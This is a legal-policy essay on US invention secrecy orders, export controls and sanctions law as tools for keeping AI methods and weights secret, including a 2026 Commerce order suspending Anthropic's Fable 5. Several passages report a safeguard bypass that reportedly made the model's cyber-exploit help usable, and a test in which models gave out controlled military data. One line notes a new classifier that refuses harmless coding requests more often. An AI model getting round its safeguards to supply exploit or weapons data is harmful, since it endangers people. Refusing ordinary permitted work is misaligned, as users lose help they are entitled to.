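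An inventor can petition the USPTO to lift the order, usually by showing that the invention is already public. The office sends the petition to the defence agency for a decision, according to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). If the agency refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Act doesn't mention any further appeal to a court. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) estimates that the office receives only five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or allow some disclosure.

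Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to apply for a patent abroad until six months after filing there, so inventors can't avoid the Act by applying abroad first. Those who file abroad without a licence can lose the American patent, and doing so wilfully is a crime with the same maximum penalty as breaking a secrecy order. Once an invention is under a secrecy order, a foreign licence requires the consent of the agency that requested the order. The licence rule does not apply to inventions made outside the United States, so a company with a laboratory in London could apply there first for work done there.

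### How many orders are in force

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes USPTO figures up to fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. The table adds two earlier years from the same organisation:

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
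| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 new private ones for fiscal 2025, but he cites no source.

The 2024 total is higher than the 6,149 orders the House committee counted at the end of 1958, a high point of the early Cold War. Agencies requested nearly three times as many new orders in 2024 as in 2023, but the reason isn't clear from the figures. The Navy and Air Force made almost four-fifths of the 2024 requests, while the Department of Energy, which would run the example project, made only one.

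Most secrecy orders cover inventions that came from government work, so they do not silence private inventors. An order can also stay in force after the technology is declassified. The House committee described radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released from secrecy in 2018 had since been patented, the USPTO had no record of any.

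### Davida's cipher device and Nicolai's voice scrambler

Inventors can defeat a secrecy order without winning in court, as two orders from 1978 show. Both came during a wider dispute between the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and civilian researchers who had begun to study encryption.

George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied to patent a device that produced a stream of digits for encrypting messages. The National Science Foundation had funded the work, so the government had rights in the invention. The House committee read the Act to mean that, for such inventions, only the agency with the property interest could request an order, and that circulating the application to the defence agencies was improper. The NSA, rather than the National Science Foundation, tried to block Davida's patent.

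The order did not last long. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) describes an order that fits Davida's case, although the letter doesn't name him. Bremer, a patent lawyer for the university's research foundation, wrote that his side had not used the formal procedure for lifting the order. The Milwaukee campus administration had taken other steps, and the agency behind the order had agreed to drop it by late July.

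Carl Nicolai and three partners invented the "phasorphone", a device that scrambled voices on telephones and citizens' band radio. It cost about $100, far less than competing devices, according to Time. The NSA offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and they refused both.

NSA officials disagreed about whether the device needed an order. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the agency's history of the episode. The NSA's research staff and the staff who protected American communications both opposed secrecy. One senior official said it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. But the Operations directorate wanted an order, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". The inventors went to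 the press, and the NSA backed down some months later, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Invention Secrecy Act*.

Publicity worked for these inventors where a formal petition might not have. Each order also drew far more attention to the invention than a routine patent would have. But few inventors have a university's support or a product that interests reporters, and those who complain publicly must not describe the invention.

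### Getting paid for silence

Under the Act, an inventor can claim compensation from the agency for damage caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention, once the USPTO finds that it would otherwise grant the patent. The two sides can agree on any sum. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Full-time federal employees who made the invention as part of their service can't sue under the Act. This would exclude much of the example project's staff.

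The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, while its patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. The department had denied ten claims and settled eight, including five during lawsuits. Congress had passed a special bill for another, and the rest were still pending.

Compensation is difficult to get partly because inventors must prove a loss. Hansen notes that compensation can't be speculative, which makes it harder to claim for a product that never reached the market. Defence agencies have argued that an inventor whose only possible customer is the government loses nothing if the government doesn't buy the invention.

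A secrecy order does not always prevent a trial. In the 1950s the physicist Otto Halpern sued over an invention for hiding objects from radar, and the government argued that his case could not go ahead while the order was in force. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1958, because Congress had promised inventors compensation and a judge could hold the trial behind closed doors.

Eugene Clift, who had invented an encryption device, did much worse. He applied for a patent in March 1968, received a secrecy order that November and got his patent in 1970 after the government lifted the order. In 1976 he sued, alleging that the government had used his device "in exact or similar form" (Burns, *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). He had to prove that the government had used it as a result of his disclosure, but the evidence was in secret files on American codes. An appeals court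 let the government withhold those files but thought the trial judge had dismissed the case too soon. Chief Judge Burns dismissed it again in 1991.

Halpern already knew the secret in his case because he had invented it, but Clift needed to see the government's secrets. An AI company that suspected the example project of using its method would also need to see them. The government still relies on the state secrets privilege. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government recently ended a lawsuit over patented software for identifying objects by claiming that the case would expose state secrets.

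### Why the Act does little for AI secrecy

The Act covers only what someone tries to patent, and nobody has to apply. A company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead, which needs no application and has no expiry date.

The Navy's lawyer explained the advantage of this in 1950. He could give anyone a barrel of his paint, he said, and they would not work out how to make it within a reasonable time. A patent application, by contrast, "is a book which tells the complete story". A company that sells access to a model is in much the same position as someone handing out the paint, because customers see the answers without learning how the company trained the model. (Distillation copies some of the model's abilities, but not the training recipe.)

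Model weights are particularly ill-suited to patents. American patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and a file of several hundred billion numbers doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. An applicant also gains little by publishing weights to protect them. Methods are better candidates. In 2025 a USPTO appeals panel accepted that a better way of training a model could qualify for a patent, though courts have rejected patents that merely apply ordinary machine learning to a new subject.

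The government has even less reason to apply for a patent. It can classify the example project's methods, and an application would only put another copy of them in another office. If the contractor applied for a patent on work done for the project, the application would contain classified information and the contractor would have to obtain a secrecy order. But the order would mostly repeat duties the contractor already had.

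### A company tries to patent the project's method

The Act could help if an outside company applied to patent a technique the project was already using. Suppose a company with no federal funding works out which eleven published techniques combine well, and in what order. It files an application without knowing that the example project has classified the same recipe.

A screener with two minutes to read the application would have to notice that it mattered. The Department of Energy could ask the USPTO to watch for this exact recipe, but that would mean sharing the secret with more people. A vaguer request, such as for any method that makes training cheaper, would protect the recipe better but might bring the department many irrelevant applications.

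If the application reached the department, the department would only have to state its opinion that publication would be detrimental to national security to get an order. It would not have to admit that it used the recipe, describe the harm or convince a judge that the harm was immediate. The application would therefore give the department a power over the company that it probably lacks over a reporter who had worked out the same recipe.

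The company could probably keep using the recipe. The Act punishes people who "publish or disclose" an invention, not those who use it, and selling access to a model doesn't reveal how the company trained it. The order would mainly affect the company's staff. Engineers who already knew the recipe could keep working with it but would need permission to explain it to a new colleague. The standard permit attached to Bremer's letter allowed disclosure to employees only for work on the invention by or for the government, so it would not have covered a commercial model.

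The rules are stranger for foreign staff, whom AI companies employ in large numbers. If an American in the United States already knew the recipe, the company would have to warn them that it was now secret. But if a foreign colleague knew it, the company would have to report this to the USPTO and would be forbidden to tell the colleague about the order. A foreign engineer who didn't know of the order could then describe the recipe at a conference without facing the criminal penalty, which applies only to people who know of the order.

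The order might also reveal information, because the company would learn which of its applications worried the Department of Energy. It would learn this even though the USPTO tells applicants that an order does not mean the government has adopted the invention or thinks it valuable.

An order also would not bind a rival that discovered the recipe independently and never applied for a patent. If the rival published it, the company under the order could ask for the order to be lifted on the ground that secrecy had become pointless. The project would therefore gain time, perhaps several months, but not control of the technique, and only when a company had applied for a patent. If the department used this power often on AI methods, more companies would keep their methods to themselves.

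### Are private orders constitutional?

A "John Doe" order is a prior restraint on someone who has never worked for the government or agreed to keep its secrets. The Federation of American Scientists calls such orders a "constitutional anomaly" and notes that nobody has successfully challenged them in court. In 1980 the House committee found that no court had considered whether the Act violated the First Amendment or whether any particular order was justified.

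The case against secrecy orders is strong. An agency can get one by asserting much less than the near-certain damage that Justices Stewart and White required in the Pentagon Papers case. The Supreme Court also held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that film censors must go to court promptly and prove their case there. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the agency never has to go to court, and it decides petitions against its own orders.

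The government's best reply is that inventors choose to apply. A patent is a legal monopoly granted by the government, and Congress can attach conditions to it. The courts used similar reasoning when they held Marchetti and Snepp to the agreements both men had signed to get their jobs. The Act also satisfies part of what White wanted in 1971, because Congress expressly authorised these orders and each one covers a single invention. It offers compensation too, which *The Progressive* could not have claimed.

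This reply justifies restricting the application better than it justifies restricting the inventor's other speech. It seems reasonable for the government to refuse to publish a dangerous document or grant a patent on it. But Marchetti and Snepp had learned the government's secrets, while a private inventor brings the government their own idea. Applying for a patent is a weak reason to take away the inventor's existing right to discuss that idea with colleagues. Courts don't usually let the government require people to give up a constitutional right in return for an unrelated benefit. The government would answer that the right and the benefit are related here, since patents exist to make inventions public.

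The courts have had few chances to settle this. Private orders are rare, and most applicants want money more than they want to publish. The agency can also drop an order at any time, as the NSA did with Nicolai's, which may free the applicant to publish before a judge can rule. It would have good reason to do so if it expected to lose, since a ruling against one private order could end all the others.

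## Export controls on technology, software and access to models

An inventor can avoid a secrecy order by never applying for a patent. Export controls can also cover privately owned technology, but they apply whether or not the owner tells the government about it. They restrict access by foreigners but not by Americans.

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and information. Most of these can go to most countries without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

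### How sharing knowledge becomes an export

The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary" and define it narrowly, to cover only information "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that BIS controls. The exact casting recipe for a high-performance jet engine blade might be controlled, but a metallurgy textbook isn't, even though it would help a company make the blades.

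Technology or source code can be exported without leaving the United States. A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or learns it in conversation or writing. The regulations treat a release inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer can make a deemed export by explaining a method to a foreign person at a whiteboard. U.S. citizens, green-card holders and most refugees are not foreign persons.

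The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A reader can learn how a program works from its source code, but mostly not from its object code. Sending object code abroad is still an export.

The first of two important exclusions is for published material, meaning unclassified technology or software that the public can get and is free to pass on. Posting something on an open website counts as publishing it, and the owner ordinarily needs no permission. An AI company might therefore need a licence to show its training code to one Chinese engineer, but not to post it online for everyone. BIS has made exceptions to this exclusion for some encryption software and for files that let 3D printers make guns, so it might try to write one for AI.

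The other exclusion is for fundamental research. It applies to work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers have not accepted secrecy restrictions. University laboratories rely on it to employ foreign students. The example project could not use the exclusion, because its staff would have accepted such restrictions.

A model built for military use could instead fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These cover weapons, related technical data and "defense services", which include helping a foreign person design or use a weapon. A foreigner who used a missile-design model might therefore receive a controlled service without receiving any of the model's code. The ITAR exclusion for public information is also narrower.

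In 2008, a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of violating export controls. He had let graduate students from China and Iran see technical data from an Air Force project to improve the flight of drones. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Working at a university did not protect him, because the project had restricted foreigners' access from the start.

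### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of AI chips. It also created the first export control on model weights, under the list number 4E091, which classed them as technology rather than software. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not to models whose weights were already public. The practical reason for this exception, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain weights after publication.

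The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the Commerce Department as saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

The rule's formal status is less clear. Removing a regulation takes a notice in the *Federal Register*, not just an announcement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. But the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), written thirteen months after the announcement, describes only a policy of not enforcing it, and Reddie also calls 4E091 unenforced. The rule therefore seems to remain in the regulations. A company that exported weights in the meantime could cite the government's statement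 in its defence, but officials could resume enforcing an existing control faster than they could write a new one.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with "classifiers", smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

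Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for specified exports. It takes effect immediately, without a public rule or a comment period. BIS has often used these letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In August 2022, for example, it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its best AI chips there, and a public rule followed in October.

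Lutnick's letter was much broader. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick gave no reason for the requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts covered, including releasing the models to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

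The letter cited two provisions:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

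The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's address or payment card doesn't reveal citizenship, and a user in Ohio might be a student from India. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

### Two accounts of the danger

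The government acted after Amazon reported that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

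Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, did that evaluation.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same.

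On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument, because its claims are specific enough for outsiders to check and the government published nothing comparable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* notes that the signatories did not deny that the models could write working exploits, but did deny that this ability was unique.

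But officials had a reasonable concern beyond this one bypass. Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, so a bypass that worked on a wide range of requests could have given the public most of the abilities Anthropic was trying to restrict. Nobody had found such a bypass, though Anthropic itself expected that someone eventually would. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for stopping the exports first and settling the technical dispute afterwards. That argument is good for a pause of a few days but weaker for one of two and a half weeks, especially if other companies were selling the same ability throughout.

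### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. The letter did not mention Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks", or the chance that the model would end up with someone else.

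Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a worldwide order.

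Anthropic also committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, another law firm, points out that his letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

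The government continued to have influence after the order ended. At its request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners on 26 June. Executive Order 14409 had set up a supposedly voluntary system for such requests. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how officials could get the next company to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

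### Is a model, an answer or a login an export?

Lutnick's letter covered "the model", but an AI company can give a foreigner the model's weights, an answer from it, or just permission to ask it questions. The legal case is different for each.

#### Weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is much more sceptical of the June order but agrees that giving someone the weights is probably a release.

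Model weights resemble object code in some ways, because people can't read them and a computer runs them. If a court classed them as object code, giving them to a foreign engineer in California would not be a deemed export, though sending them to China would still be an export. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by listing weights as technology. The June letter didn't address it.

A control on weights would also have done little about the problem officials described, because Fable 5's customers never received its weights, which stayed on servers. The control would have applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

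#### Answers

Rozenshtein's more ambitious argument is that a model's output might itself count as technology. If technology is any information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, the term might cover an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber tool, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* provides some evidence for this argument. The Law Reform Institute, with help from an ITAR expert, put direct questions to public models from four leading American developers and did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one kind of military equipment. The result shows that the legal problem exists but not how dangerous it is, because the testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

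The article argues that the company running a closed model is the exporter, because it controls who can use the model. The company could face civil liability even if a user tricked the model, because civil penalties don't require fault. The exclusion for published information would not always protect the company. Even if a model learned only from public pages, an answer that combines them in a new way has never been published, and sending it to one customer doesn't publish it.

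If this is right, AI companies may already be exporting controlled information every day without licences. They could not easily stop, because an expert may need hours to classify a single answer, and may have to know the user's nationality and check what is already public. A court would probably hesitate to interpret the regulations as requiring this for every chatbot reply.

The theory also only partly fits the Amazon report. BIS controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", but its rules exempt sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it. Much of what Fable 5 does for a company checking its own code would probably be exempt.

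#### Remote access

Lutnick's letter depended on a third idea, that letting a foreigner use a model is itself an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects mainly to this idea. BIS has usually treated a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and it explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" does not count as a release. A Fable 5 user sees a reply in a browser and learns nothing about the model's weights, architecture or code.

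Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to train a rival model. The essay compares this to object code, which the deemed export rule doesn't cover even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The case for control is even weaker for distillation in one respect, because distillation doesn't recover the training recipe.

Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. These opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Agencies can change their positions, but they usually have to acknowledge and explain the change, and Lutnick did neither.

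In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the order. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

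#### Which view is more convincing?

Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay both doubt that remote access alone is an export. Rozenshtein still calls the legal framework "facially plausible", because Commerce could say it was controlling the model's dangerous answers and had to block all foreign access until Anthropic's filters were reliable. The essay replies that the letter did not mention answers or name any controlled item they would help to build. It also notes that an answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, so access to the model gives only potential access to the answer.

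The essay is more convincing about the letter Lutnick sent than about a narrower one, which Rozenshtein's theory might support. The narrower letter would have named particular kinds of cyber tool and required a licence for a service that gave foreigners working instructions for them. Commerce would then have needed evidence that Fable 5 often gave foreigners such instructions.

The essay is less persuasive when it suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software because so many people used Fable 5. The public could query the model but not download it, so Anthropic had not published the software.

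The two provisions in the letter raise further doubts. The military intelligence rule is tied to listed countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Commerce might argue that users in friendly countries could pass answers on to China, but so could Americans, and the order left them free to use the model.

Section 4817 helps the government by expressly mentioning informing a person that they need a licence, but it applies to technology that officials have already identified through an interagency process with public comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler later testified that the is-informed letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Is-informed letters in general may not need that review, but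 this doesn't explain how Commerce met the condition in section 4817.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce use one of its more orderly options, a temporary category called 0Y521, which lets BIS control a new item by publishing a description that applies to every company. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. A similar rule could set a threshold for cyber ability, so developers would know in advance whether their models crossed it.

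### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute allow. To save its business, Legion also asked to have its access restored while the case continued, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026).

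The controls ended a week later, and there is no sign that the court has ruled on whether they were lawful. The government could argue that the dispute is over, and Legion could reply that Commerce has expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Courts sometimes still decide a case when the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct but could resume it.

Even a live case would be hard to win, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore can't win just by showing that Lutnick gave no reasons or ignored old BIS opinions. It would have to show that he violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, and the Supreme Court warned in 2025 that claims of exceeding a statute rarely succeed. Even if the legal theory behind the order is weak, it may survive for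 years because no judge gets to test it.

A company that receives such a letter also has good reasons not to sue. Anthropic wanted its models back quickly, and it got them back in 18 days by negotiating. It also depends on the Commerce Department for future exports.

### Sanctions law and informational materials

The President could use sanctions to avoid the argument about what counts as an export. Once the President declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allows control of transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to bar the supply of some cloud services to Russia, so remote access to a model is much less of a problem under sanctions than under export controls.

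However, IEEPA has an exception that export regulations generally lack. Under the Berman Amendment of 1988, the President may not use the Act to restrict "information or informational materials", and Congress later specified that the exception applies regardless of format. The Act's examples include publications, films and compact discs. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked a ban on new downloads of TikTok, partly because the app carried such materials.

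It is unclear how this exception applies to AI. The Treasury reads it to cover only works that already exist when the transaction takes place. A chatbot's reply doesn't exist until someone asks for it, so it might fall outside the exception, whereas a finished file of weights might fall inside. If so, weights would be the hardest part of a model to control under sanctions, even though they are the easiest to control under export regulations. But a judge might decide that weights are a working product rather than information in the ordinary sense, and so fall outside the exception.

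Section 4817, which Lutnick cited, does not let Commerce control anything that IEEPA's exceptions describe. Legion has argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which one of those exceptions covers. If a court agreed, the government could rely only on the letter's other legal ground, the military intelligence rule.

The Berman Amendment would not help someone who leaked the example model, because it excludes acts that the espionage laws prohibit, as well as some exports that Congress had already restricted for national security reasons.

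### What export law could do for the example project

Export controls would be most useful where classification is weakest. For example, officials could not simply classify the contractor's older method for generating training data, but Commerce could try to require a licence before the company shared it with a foreigner, without anyone having to buy the method first. The company would probably have to move its foreign engineers to other work or apply for a licence for each of them, which could be very disruptive for an AI laboratory.

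Commerce would still need a legal basis. Existing lists don't cover general methods for training language models, and companies can export most of these methods to most countries without a licence. An is-informed letter based on the military intelligence rule would be quicker than a new rule, but it would bind only the contractor. Commerce would have to send another letter to every other company that knew the method, and it might not be able to identify them all. Like a secrecy order, each letter would also reveal the government's interest.

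None of these letters would stop the contractor from selling the method to an American competitor. The competitor could use it to train a commercial model, and its American engineers could discuss it freely with one another. A company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person under these rules even if foreigners own it, though its foreign staff are. To keep the example model from American firms and citizens, the government would have to use classification, contracts or some other law.

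The June order kept Fable 5 from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. Another administration might deliberately use a rule about foreigners to shut off a model for everyone. This tactic would work less well each time, because companies can start checking customers' nationality before the next order. It also would not stop an American company from running a product on its own computers for American staff.

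The weights of the example model are a different case because officials could classify them. Export law would then mainly add another criminal charge. Suppose someone leaked the weights and an American with no connection to the project sent a copy to a friend in Brazil. The weights would still be subject to export control, because the exclusion for published software covers only unclassified material. But prosecutors would have to prove that the sender knew the export was unlawful. Giving a copy to a neighbour who was a US citizen would not be an export.

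Unclassified work is much easier to release. If an American university group discovers the project's recipe of eleven techniques through ordinary research, it can publish the result, and the export regulations no longer apply to what it published. The Commerce Department could send the group a letter beforehand to try to stop publication, but the 1990s cases on encryption code suggest that a court would treat this as a restraint on speech. A laboratory in Paris that found the same recipe independently would not need to consider American export law. If a rival in the United States lawfully published the weights of an equally good model, anyone could download them, including foreign armies.

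## Private researchers who find the same techniques

Suppose a company and a university group each discover the example project's recipe of eleven training techniques without access to the project. The company wants to use the recipe in its next model, and the university group wants to publish it. Independent rediscovery like this is the hardest case for secrecy law because nobody has broken a promise or stolen anything. It has happened before, most famously in cryptography.

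### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they didn't need to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, and GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret.

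In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea, along with a method very similar to Williamson's. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. None of them knew about the British work. GCHQ had the general idea about six years before Diffie and Hellman published it, and Cocks's method less than four years before RSA was announced. It publicly acknowledged its discoveries only in 1997, when public-key methods already protected much of the internet's commerce.

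Other secrets in the same field lasted longer. IBM researchers designing an encryption standard in 1974 knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, but kept it quiet at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique in 1990. For much of that time, very few people outside government studied ciphers. A secret training technique would probably stay secret for less time, because thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for ways to make models better and cheaper.

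### The NSA and the academics

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. He warned that its members might break arms export rules by discussing cryptography at meetings open to foreigners. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, but the letter frightened people. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented two graduate students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyer thought a prosecution would be much more dangerous for them than for a tenured professor. The government didn't prosecute anyone.

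The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel undermined the threat in May 1978, when it advised the President's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. It thought a review scheme with precise standards and proper procedural safeguards might be lawful, but nobody had written one.

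The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, still wanted some way to see papers before publication. The American Council on Education set up a group of academics, with an NSA representative, to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors could send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, but authors could refuse any request. George Davida, whose secrecy order the NSA had dropped three years earlier, sat on the group and dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would harm research.

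Some researchers took part in the scheme, but it had no power over those who didn't. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, but John Gilmore got a copy and posted it on the internet.

The company in the example might willingly accept a similar request, because it could keep using the recipe and does not want competitors to learn it. The university group has much more to lose, because academics build careers on publishing first. A voluntary scheme would therefore work best with researchers who already have a commercial reason for secrecy.

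### The bird flu papers

The government has more influence when it pays for the research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted papers to journals on how bird flu might start spreading between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams' work. That December a US advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods.

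The panel could only give advice. The journals were willing to cut material from the papers if the government found a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. But if the government restricted the papers, they might lose the export rules' exclusion for fundamental research, and sharing the full versions with foreign scientists could then require licences. In March 2012 the panel reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

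The Dutch government took the most forceful legal step when it told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right.

The American government later relied mainly on its control of funding. It required agencies to review certain kinds of risky research they paid for, and in 2014 it stopped funding some experiments. The Department of Energy could likewise refuse to renew a grant for research on training methods. That would be a serious threat to a university laboratory, but it would come too late if the laboratory had already found the recipe, and it would have little effect on a company with its own money.

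### Directive 189

The government has also limited its own use of this influence. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities, and some agencies tried to restrict unclassified research. President Reagan settled the dispute over these restrictions in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189.

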